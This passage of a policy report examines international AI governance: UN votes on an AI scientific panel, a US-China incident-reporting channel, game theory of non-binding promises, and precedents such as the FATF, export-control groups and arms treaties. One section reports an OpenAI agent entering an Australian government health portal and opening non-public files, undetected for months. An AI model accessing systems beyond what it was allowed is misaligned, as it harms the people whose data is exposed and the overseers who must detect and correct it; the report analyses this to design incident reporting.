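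The government institutes do more of the technical work. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit, and both institutes have tested some companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. In November 2024, an international network launched with ten members, including Australia, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. Its members have run joint tests to learn why two institutes can examine the same model and get different results. For example, one may give an agent more time or better tools than the other, and so find it more dangerous. International rules based on what a model can do would not work without agreement on such details.

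The institutes' access depends on the companies' goodwill, and the network cannot stop a release. China's absence is a bigger problem. If a Chinese developer tests a model by one method and an American developer by another, neither government has much reason to trust the other country's results.

### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that could quickly impose a legal duty on every member state. It could, for instance, require each state to make its AI developers report serious incidents. Resolution 1540 on biological weapons is a precedent for such a duty. The decision would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto.

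The Council first held a formal meeting on AI in July 2023. At its meeting in September 2026, it heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to the Russian technology site CNews, the American representative firmly opposed managing AI globally or handing responsibility for it to international organisations. China called for limits and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that some major powers wanted to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

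The United States and China disagree so much that the Council is unlikely to impose anything soon. It can still question company executives in public, and their answers become part of the record. The scientific panel could do something similar, but an invitation from the Council is harder to refuse.

### What the major powers want from the UN

Two votes in 2026 show the positions fairly well. In February the Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. In November its Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57.

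| | Panel appointments, February | Russian draft, November | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Opposed | Keep the UN from regulating AI |
| China | For | For | UN-led rules, with more help for developing countries |
| Russia | For | For (introduced it) | A central UN role in civilian AI, and wider access to the technology |
| European Union | For | Opposed | An independent panel and a Dialogue open to companies and civil society |
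| Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries | Supported the panel | Split | A fair share in AI and in writing its rules |

The American delegate called the two UN bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports that she also refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the panel opaquely.

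The charge of overreach is weak. The panel writes reports and the Dialogue holds meetings, and neither can regulate an American company. The worry about influence deserves more attention. Ukraine, which supports the panel, abstained because it believed the expert Russia nominated had close ties to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. A member with such ties could try to soften a finding. But 40 experts of many nationalities would have to let this happen, and American participation would make it less likely.

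Of the UN's 193 members, 117 voted in favour and 72 did not take part in the vote. The size of the majority matters less than the position of the one large country in the minority, because that country's companies hold much of the information the panel needs.

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said it also aimed to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising the technology. China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to the Russian news site Nakanune.

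Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Kommersant and other Russian outlets give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. On either count, only about two-fifths of UN members supported the draft. It was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

Chumakov accused the Western states of using tricks to put off important decisions. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate review of UN digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States instead objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

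Some of the 57 countries that voted against the Russian draft still supported a UN role. The EU had welcomed the panel in February in a statement that Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland joined, and all of them opposed the draft. They may have distrusted Russia. Russia argues for a central UN role in civilian AI, while its ambassador sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news. The UN would then mainly influence civilian uses, which matter least to Russia's armed forces.

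Developing countries were also divided. Cuba said they needed a real role in creating AI and setting its rules, while Paraguay voted against the draft. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Mexico, which is outside the Group of 77, voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia's complaint is probably the easiest to fix, since a few governments could pay for the travel without agreeing on anything else.

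### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States objects to the UN more than to diplomacy. American officials led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with Chinese officials led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as candid and constructive. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

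Each government published its own version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November". The two versions were otherwise the same in substance.

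To send a useful warning through such a channel, the two governments would have to get through roughly these steps:

1. A company notices that one of its models has caused, or might cause, serious harm in the other country.
2. The company tells its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents.
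3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on, using a threshold that both governments have accepted.
4. They send a message to a named office with technical staff, which has to be able to check it and act on it.

The governments had made little of this public by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on incidents with serious physical or economic effects, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

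Chinese commentators have asked for something firmer. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the two sides to define what counts as a major risk and set deadlines for reporting, and called for constraints on a government that fails to report. Its commentary, republished in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, also quoted a Californian state senator's suggestion that California could go first if Washington moved slowly. Such constraints would bring the channel closer to a legal duty, which the Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting.

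On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that each should be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails", but there were no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

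Bessent was more specific about military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes an agreement that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The word "major" could exclude most individual strikes. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said AI should always remain under human control. But the two presidents did discuss civilian and military AI together, which the UN panel may not do.

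The formal exchange between the United States and China due in November had not taken place by the 25th. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, as part of their trade talks. The link to trade gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings, but also exposes it to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The Biden administration had held only one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

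Chan thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The incident channel is a more modest aim. It has a clear advantage over anything at the UN because the two governments have authority over nearly all the leading companies, but it leaves out every other country an AI agent might reach. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump again opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports, so the United States seems unlikely to extend the arrangement through the UN.

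### The breach of an Australian government portal

Australia has already had the kind of incident that a notification procedure is meant for. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health data and opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of it in August, but the Australian government did not know until 10 September.

The two delays here have different remedies. The company took between one and three months to learn what its agent had done. The Australian government learned of it 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August the company found out.

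A voluntary procedure could have shortened the second delay. Suppose the members of the institute network, which includes Australia and the United States, had agreed that developers should report any unauthorised access to a government system within three days of discovering it, and had each named an office to receive the reports. If OpenAI had followed this procedure, Australia would have known one to five weeks sooner. Its officials could have used that time to secure the portal, find out whose data the files contained and check whether other systems had the same weakness.

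This would have been a real improvement at little cost. Much of the delay after a company discovers a breach can come from confusion about whom to tell, how much to say and whether the lawyers agree. An agreed form and a telephone number help with all of that. The UN's directory of cyber contacts would have been less useful, because it connects governments with one another and in this case the company had the information.

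But the procedure would have relied on OpenAI to decide that the incident qualified and to report it even if it was embarrassing. It would not have affected the first delay. The table compares the procedure with what a law could have required.

| Stage | Voluntary procedure | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| June: the agent opens the files | No effect | Could require companies to restrict and supervise their agents |
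| August: OpenAI finds out | Could encourage companies to check their logs | Could require monitoring and records, with penalties for neglect |
| 10 September: Canberra finds out | Could set a deadline that a willing company would meet | Could make the deadline enforceable |
| Afterwards: the investigation | The company chooses what to share | Could give officials a right to see logs and question staff |

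Existing laws only partly cover the reporting of AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The law's definition of such an incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably does not cover an agent that opened some files. Neither law gives Australia a right to be told about incidents.

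Australia could pass its own law without waiting for a treaty, and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to comply because it sells its products there. A smaller or poorer country would have less leverage, and a company with no customers or staff there could probably ignore its law. Such countries would benefit most from an international duty.

Australia is also a close ally of the United States, so officials in Canberra were unlikely to mistake the breach for an American attack. If the portal had been Chinese, the delay could have been dangerous. The researcher Christopher LaRoche told The Straits Times he doubted that either the United States or China could currently assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A prompt warning would make that assurance more believable, because a government that learns of a breach from its own investigators will wonder why the other side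 kept quiet. But even with a hotline or a reporting law, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to warn anyone in June, because it did not yet know what its agent had done.

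## When do states keep promises that are not legally binding?

Slow detection was a large part of the problem in the Australian case, and the speed of detection is also central to the theory of why states keep their promises. States tend to keep a promise, binding or not, if they gain little by breaking it or if others would soon find out and respond. Legal form matters less than people often assume, and it matters mainly because the consequences of getting caught are worse when the promise is binding. The evidence from finance and export controls broadly fits this account, though none of it comes from anything close to a controlled experiment.

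### What legal form adds

In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) describes informal agreements as the most common form of cooperation between states. A treaty makes a state's promise more credible by publicly staking the state's reputation on it. Governments choose informal agreements when they want to avoid a visible pledge or a fight over ratification, settle something quickly or quietly, or be able to change the deal later. They do this even on very important matters. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by informal agreement, and kept secret the part about American missiles in Turkey.

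SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, shows that a promise can last for years without legal force. The US Senate never approved it, and Ronald Reagan campaigned against it. But in 1981 his State Department said that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviets showed the same restraint. Lipson records that the United States first exceeded the overall limits in December 1986, a year after the treaty would have expired, and justified this as a response to Soviet violations. Each side could count most of the other's missile silos and bombers by satellite. This probably did more to preserve the limits than the treaty's unfinished legal status did to weaken them.

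Other informal deals have collapsed. In its last years, the postwar system of fixed exchange rates relied on an unwritten understanding that European central banks would not convert their main dollar holdings into gold. Lipson writes that France and Germany gave up on this understanding because they believed the United States had stopped doing its part, which was to restrain inflation and avoid large deficits.

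Political scientists often rank agreements by how strongly they bind states, how precise they are, and how much authority they give a third party to interpret and apply them. "Hard law" scores high on all three, and "soft law" is weaker on at least one. Soft law is easier to agree on and requires states to give up less sovereignty. It also suits subjects that governments don't yet understand well, because they can learn from a loose rule before tightening it. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but soft on third-party authority, because it has no inspection body.

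*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) argues that an agreement is either legally binding or not, whereas the depth of the change it requires and the strength of its monitoring can vary continuously. Raustiala would therefore call a vague treaty a binding agreement with little content, not soft law. Separating these features is more useful for AI because it directs attention to what a text requires and who checks compliance, which diplomats can improve even if they can't agree on a treaty.

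Two of his examples show how separate these features are. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that, according to the White House, codified reductions the two presidents had already announced. The treaty set up no inspections of its own. The 1988 Basel Accord, which set minimum capital levels for international banks, came from a committee whose conclusions have no legal force, yet well over 100 countries adopted the standard.

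Many treaties also lack features that people associate with law, such as procedures for resolving disputes. According to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020), about half of a random sample of agreements registered with the UN had such a provision. The share was below a third for environmental agreements and about twice as high for human rights agreements.

Guzman finds it puzzling that states deliberately make their promises less credible, since they have few ways of enforcing commitments to begin with. His explanation is that a penalty between states often destroys value instead of transferring it. A court can make a company that breaks a contract pay the victim, but when a state breaks a promise and its partner retaliates by cutting off cooperation, both usually lose. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) argues that states may prefer a softer promise when this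 expected loss is greater than the benefit of better compliance. A softer promise would make sense for a rule that governments are likely to break by accident, such as a three-day deadline for reporting AI incidents.

Outside enforcement might even do harm. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite studies of individual contracting in which the threat of sanctions seemed to displace people's own willingness to cooperate. It is doubtful that foreign ministries react the same way. The effect is a reason not to attach penalties to every promise, but it is a weak argument against penalties for a state that plans to cheat anyway.

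### Coordination problems and secret breaches

Some rules need no enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. For example, pilots and air traffic controllers from different countries use agreed English phrases, and a country that insisted on its own phrases would mainly endanger its own flights. In coordination problems like this one, states may argue about which standard to choose, but once most have adopted one, the rest have good reason to follow. Guzman and Meyer give coordination as another reason why states choose non-binding rules.

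The harder case is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states do better if both keep the promise than if neither does, but each does best by breaking it while the other keeps it. Suppose two rivals agree not to plant hidden access in each other's power grids. Both are safer if both comply, but a government that cheats undetected gains a weapon for a future crisis and gives up nothing.

Many AI proposals combine coordination problems with commitments that parties may have reason to break. Agreeing on a form for reporting incidents is a coordination problem, because any reasonable form will do. But after an embarrassing incident, a government or company may prefer not to send the form and hope that nobody notices.

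Whether states keep a non-binding promise also depends on how much they would gain by breaking it. Verdier argues in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that informal arrangements can last in mild versions of the prisoner's dilemma, provided that states have other options if cooperation fails. "Security" is therefore too broad a category to predict whether a voluntary rule will hold. A pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, for example, may be fairly easy to keep because few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine, even secretly.

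### A worked example with two states

A simple calculation compares the speed of detection with the size of the penalty. In it, two states have promised each other restraint, and each decides in every period whether to keep the promise.

- If both keep it, each receives 3.
- If one secretly breaks it, that state receives 5 until the other finds out.
- If both break it, each receives 1.

The victim of a secret breach receives less than 3, but its exact loss doesn't affect the other state's temptation to breach. The breach is discovered after $k$ periods, and the victim then abandons restraint permanently. A government values a gain in the next period at $d$ times the same gain now. If a period is one year and $d = 0.8$, a gain of 3 is worth 2.4 today if it comes next year and 1.92 if it comes in two years.

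Keeping the promise forever is worth $3/(1-d)$. Breaking it brings 5 in each of the first $k$ periods and 1 in every period after that:

$$\frac{5(1-d^k)}{1-d} + \frac{d^k}{1-d}$$

A government keeps its promise if doing so is worth at least as much as breaking it. Multiplying both sides of this inequality by $1-d$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4d^k$, which simplifies to $d^k \ge 0.5$. If discovery takes one period, $d$ has to be at least 0.50. If it takes four, $d$ has to be at least about 0.84, so only a much more patient government will keep its promise.

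Now suppose the victim also imposes a penalty, such as trade sanctions that it could lawfully apply only because the promise was in a treaty. The penalty cuts the cheater's payoff after discovery from 1 to 0. The condition becomes $d^k \ge 0.4$, and if discovery takes four periods, the minimum $d$ falls only to about 0.80.

| Periods until discovery | Minimum $d$ if restraint simply ends | Minimum $d$ with the added penalty |
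|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The victim would have to push the cheater's payoff down to −27 in every later period to make a four-period delay as safe as a one-period delay is without the penalty. The benefit of mutual restraint is only 3, so a penalty that large is hard to imagine short of war. A government would gain far more from cutting the delay from four periods to one than from moderately tougher sanctions.

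The value of $d$ depends on how long an agreement is likely to stay useful, as well as on a government's patience. If there is a one in five chance each year that new technology will make the agreement pointless, even a perfectly patient government should give next year's benefits a weight of at most 0.8. That is too low to sustain restraint when discovery takes four years and no penalty follows. This is a real concern for AI, because a rule about today's models may be of little use in two years.

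### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that both sides know exactly what counts as a breach. Lipson describes a long-standing understanding between the United States and Israel that barred covert operations against each other. Both still expected some spying, and American officials distinguished discreet intelligence-gathering from running paid agents inside the other government. A vague AI pledge would raise similar arguments, such as whether a state that promised to keep a human in every targeting decision complies if it gives that person 20 seconds to approve each one.

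It also assumes that breaches are always discovered and that mistakes never happen. If one state wrongly blames the other for an attack by criminals, permanent retaliation destroys a useful agreement. Real governments forgive some breaches, which limits the damage from false alarms but reduces the penalty for cheating. Some breaches might also bring such a large advantage that the victim can't respond. If a secret AI programme gave one country lasting military dominance, that country would have little reason to care what happened later.

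When more than two states are involved, each may hope that another will take on the burden of punishing a state that cheats. Even two patient states that can detect cheating quickly may keep distrusting each other, because a state that expects its partner to break the promise does best by breaking it too. A working group could help simply by giving each state a reason to expect the other to keep the promise.

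Detecting broken promises depends partly on an agreement's legal form. States could photograph missile silos by satellite without permission, but inspectors usually need a treaty to enter a foreign laboratory. This supports choosing the legal form that allows faster detection, which will sometimes be a binding one.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The best evidence that a non-binding body can change what governments do comes from the Financial Action Task Force. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its members added terrorist financing to its work after the September 2001 attacks. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to following its 40 recommendations, none of which are legally binding.

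1. Officials from other countries and the secretariat study a country's laws, then visit to question its regulators, police and banks.
2. They publish ratings of its laws and of how well these work in practice. Members discuss the draft, but a rating generally stands unless they agree to change it, so the country under review cannot block a bad one by itself.
3. A country that does badly gets time to improve. If it doesn't, members can place it on a public "grey list" with an action plan, or in the worst cases on a blacklist.
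4. Banks and investors may then check its payments more closely, charge more or stop doing business there.
5. Once the country has completed its plan, reviewers visit to confirm this and members take it off the list.

Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 action items across two plans. During that period, its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. The case suggests that listing can push a government to act on a sensitive security matter, though Pakistan also needed international loans and wanted better relations with the United States.

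Julia Morse, a political scientist, tested the effect across many countries in a 2019 article. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the task force recommends, following a change in the listing procedure in 2010. Listed countries acted sooner, and the effect was stronger for countries with more to lose in international financial markets. Morse argues that the task force supplies information and the banks do much of the punishing.

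Under the 2010 procedure, a country came up for review if it failed at least 10 of the 16 most important recommendations, so the listed countries were not a random group. This rule makes it less likely that members listed governments they disliked. But countries with worse laws also had more room to improve, and may have faced pressure from donors and neighbours at the same time. Morse's finding about financial exposure is what one would expect if markets were the cause, and general pressure to reform would not obviously produce it.

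In a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a grey-listing. Some of this very large drop may reflect other troubles in the same countries, but even a much smaller loss would concern a finance minister.

Countries comply less in practice than on paper. In 2022 the task force reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012. But it found that only 9% effectively ensured that officials could learn who really owned a company. Passing a law to get off the list is easier than prosecuting influential people under that law, and reviewers who visit every few years can check laws more reliably than prosecutions.

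The task force also has less influence over its strongest members. Its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for information on company ownership, but the country's other ratings were good enough to keep it from being listed. Members suspended Russia in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but over the following year Ukraine tried and failed to have Russia blacklisted. The threat of listing works best on governments that need foreign capital and have few allies among the members.

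### The nuclear and missile suppliers

Export-control groups are closer to AI in subject, because they deal with technology that has both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Both groups make decisions by consensus and have no underlying treaty.

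Under the missile group's strictest rule, members promise a strong presumption against exporting complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members have an incentive to break this rule, because if one country turns down a buyer, a competitor can make the sale. They therefore notify one another when they refuse an export, and the others are supposed to consult before approving essentially the same one.

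Each government puts the guidelines into effect through its own licensing law. A company that ships a controlled rocket motor without a licence commits a crime under that law, even though its government's promise to other states is only political. This could work for AI companies too, and it weakens the argument that a voluntary agreement between states can't constrain private firms. But each government still has to pass the law and investigate breaches.

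The missile group's best-known success is probably the cancellation of the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. The partners relied on European companies for parts and expertise. Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s as suppliers withdrew and the United States pressed it to stop. Argentina had also returned to civilian rule and was settling its rivalry with Brazil, so the guidelines were not the only cause. North Korea, which had never joined the group, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan during this period.

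The groups' clearest failures happened openly. China built additional reactors in Pakistan and said an older deal covered them, which other nuclear suppliers disputed. In 2008 the United States persuaded the suppliers to exempt India from a rule that buyers must accept international inspections at all their nuclear facilities. In 2020 the United States failed to win agreement on looser missile rules for slower drones and announced that it would interpret the existing rules more loosely anyway. In each case no member was prepared to penalize the stronger state, and fast detection deters a government only if others are willing to respond.

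It is hard to estimate how much difference the groups made overall. The founders were mostly allies who already wanted to limit these sales, so a high rate of compliance would be weak evidence that the groups changed their behaviour. In 1990 Congress also passed a law that penalises foreign companies for certain missile sales, which gave some exporters a reason to follow the guidelines even if their own governments did not care about them. There is also no comparable group of suppliers that operated without guidelines or American pressure.

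The consensus rule has caused further trouble since Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and has blocked many proposed additions to its control lists. In 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and several other members instead used their national laws to adopt matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. This avoided Russia's veto but left Russia out of the new controls.

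### Do treaties do better?

The weaknesses of voluntary agreements would be a strong argument for treaties if treaties reliably achieved their aims. In the largest review of the evidence, published in the scientific journal *PNAS* in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 with better designs. They concluded that treaties, except those on trade and finance, had mostly failed to produce their intended effects.

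The review found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to make treaties in other fields more effective. It also suggested that successful treaties worked mainly through socialisation and norms rather than slower legal processes. A non-binding text might produce some of the same social pressure. But the review compared having a treaty with having none, not with having a voluntary agreement, so it can't show that a declaration on military AI would work as well as a convention.

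All such studies are vulnerable to selection bias, and combining 82 of them doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. States tend to join agreements they already intend to keep, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. Governments may also write treaties for their hardest problems, which makes treaties look less effective than they are.

In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had formally accepted an IMF rule against restricting payments for current transactions, such as imports, mostly complied with it. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that they complied largely because they already differed from countries that had not accepted the rule, rather than because it constrained them. When she adjusted for those differences, most of the apparent effect of accepting the rule disappeared.

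A high compliance rate can also be misleading, because the target may have been easy to meet. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that the Kyoto Protocol measured cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990 emissions. Russia's emissions had already fallen steeply when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it could comply without doing anything new. A military AI pledge that matches what armies already do would also have a high compliance rate.

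### Which conditions do AI working groups meet?

Promises about AI differ widely in how tempting they are to break and how soon others would find out. The table gives a rough judgement of both for several promises that governments have made or discussed.

| Promise | Gain from a secret breach | When others would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Use common methods to test AI models | Small | Fairly soon, if other institutes repeat the tests |
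| Keep a working contact point for emergencies | Small | At the next test message |
| Report serious AI incidents to affected countries | Moderate, since silence avoids embarrassment | Perhaps never |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | Probably small | Perhaps never |
| Give humans real control over military strikes | Large in a fast-moving war | Rarely, unless insiders talk |
| Leave critical infrastructure alone | Large in a crisis | Damage at once, hidden access perhaps years later |

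Working groups are well suited to the first two promises because they can agree on a method or a form, and members have little reason to depart from it. The nuclear pledge may also hold without inspections if leaders fear an accidental launch as much as they say they do.

The last two promises are much less secure. If the payoffs resembled those in the worked example and each period were a year, a five-year delay would require $d$ to be at least 0.87. Chinese hackers reportedly kept their access to some American networks for about five years. No UN working group on AI has investigators who could shorten the delay, and a sceptical government would probably refuse them access.

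Theorists consider repeated contact important for keeping non-binding promises, and working groups provide it. A government that breaks a promise has to face the same diplomats at the next meeting. Permanent bodies such as the Global Mechanism on cyber security provide this contact more reliably than a single summit, but it only helps if the state attends and cares what the others think. Precise texts would also help, because governments can't shame a state for breaking a rule if nobody can define what the rule requires.

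A credible response is harder to arrange because AI has no equivalent of the banks that punish grey-listed countries. Investors, insurers and business customers could partly fill that role if an independent body rated how well each country supervises its AI developers. A country trying to attract data centres might care a great deal about a bad rating. The United States and China would care less, because they have large markets of their own and most of the leading AI companies.

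The task force's procedure is still worth copying for incident reporting, where the temptation to break a promise is moderate and a reviewer could learn a lot by asking for a company's records. States could volunteer for peer review, in which officials from several countries would check whether national authorities receive reports and pass them on. The reviewers' ratings should stand unless members agree to change them, because if states could veto their own reviews, all of them would probably get flattering ones. A working group could recommend all this without a treaty, but its consensus rule would let Russia or the United States block the recommendation.

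## Do working groups lead to treaties or delay them?

A non-binding text can serve as the first draft of a treaty. Diplomats agree on definitions and principles before any state is legally committed, and treaty negotiators can reuse them later. But many campaigners suspect that opponents of a treaty agree to talks in order to postpone it. There are historical examples of both. Consensus talks led to treaties when the states with the relevant technology were willing to accept one. When some of those states refused, the others got a treaty only by bypassing their veto. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the states with the technology have so far not all been willing to accept a treaty, and the others have not bypassed their veto.

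| Subject | Convened by | Decision rule | Years to an adopted text | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | General Assembly | Consensus | 4 (1962–66) | US, Soviet Union, UK and France joined by 1970, China in 1983 |
| Blinding lasers | CCW parties | Consensus | 1 (1994–95) | All five joined, the US last, in 2009 |
| Arms trade | General Assembly | Consensus, then a vote | 7 (2006–13) | UK and France joined, then China in 2020; US and Russia did not |
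| Landmines | Canada, after CCW talks | Two-thirds vote if needed | 1 (1996–97) | UK and France joined; US, Russia and China did not |
| Cluster munitions | Norway, after CCW talks | Two-thirds vote if needed | 1 (2007–08) | UK and France joined; US, Russia and China did not |

The starting dates are debatable. Sweden and Switzerland first raised blinding lasers in 1986, and counting from then would make the time to a treaty nine years instead of one. All five cases ended in a treaty, so they can't show how often working groups succeed. The CCW parties have talked for many years about mines other than anti-personnel mines, mainly anti-vehicle mines. At the 2021 Review Conference, the ICRC regretted that they had again failed to agree on concrete action.

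### Outer space

The General Assembly made its outer space committee permanent in December 1959. The committee worked by consensus from its first meeting, and both superpowers accepted this, according to *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space*, a paper by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank critical of the UN. Four states submitted five drafts of general principles between September 1962 and April 1963, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

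The Soviet Union had wanted to condemn spy satellites and to reserve space for governments. It dropped its demand on satellites and accepted a compromise on companies, which could operate in space as long as their governments authorised and supervised them and bore international responsibility for the companies' activities. The UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* without a vote in December 1963.

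Two years later the Assembly asked the committee to consider turning the principles into an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty in June 1966, and the Assembly approved the final text in December. According to NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, the treaty built on the declaration and added new provisions. It forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. This rule also began as a political promise, which the superpowers made in 1963.

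Six months is very fast for a treaty of this importance. The declaration helped because it left much less to negotiate, but both superpowers also wanted the treaty. Neither wanted the other to claim the Moon, a warhead in orbit was harder to control than one in a silo, and neither had an orbital arsenal to give up.

### Lasers and landmines at the same conference

At their first Review Conference, in Vienna in autumn 1995, the CCW parties adopted a ban on blinding lasers but deadlocked over landmines. The same states negotiated both issues under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone cannot explain the deadlock.

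The ICRC had prepared the laser ban with several meetings of doctors, laser specialists and military experts between 1989 and 1991. Government experts took up the subject in 1994 while preparing for the Vienna conference. The US military was developing laser weapons at the time and initially resisted a ban. Three weeks before the conference, however, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol uses similar wording. It bans a weapon that few armies had, and it lets them keep using the lasers they relied on for measuring distance or guiding bombs, even if these occasionally injure someone's eyes.

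Landmines were cheap, and armies worldwide had stockpiled them. When the CCW parties reconvened in 1996, they agreed only on tighter rules for using mines. That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. The governments finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for mines in Korea, but it had no veto there and the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

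The CCW talks were still useful to the states that left them, because they had produced a text that those states could examine for loopholes. The 1996 rules defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The negotiators of the ban kept the definition but removed the word "primarily", because a manufacturer could have claimed that its mine had some other main purpose.

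The treaty banning cluster munitions came about in a similar way. In November 2006 the CCW parties could not agree to negotiate one, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo, where 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. It was adopted in Dublin in May 2008. The CCW parties went on discussing a weaker protocol, which the United States supported. In 2011 about 50 states used the consensus rule to block it, many because it would have permitted weapons that they had already banned. The rule can therefore also protect states that want stricter law.

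### How the Arms Trade Treaty got past a veto

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, has the closest resemblance to what supporters of working groups hope for.

1. In December 2006 the General Assembly asked for states' views and for an expert group to examine whether a binding treaty was feasible. Only the United States voted against.
2. In 2008 experts from 28 states met and reported, rather thinly, that the matter needed further consideration.
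3. In 2009 an open-ended group met twice. That October the Obama administration came out in favour of a treaty, provided that the negotiating conference worked by consensus. In December the Assembly scheduled a four-week conference for 2012 to write a legally binding instrument.
4. In July 2012 the conference ended without a treaty after the United States, followed by Russia, asked for more time.
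5. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a second conference.
6. On 2 April 2013 the treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

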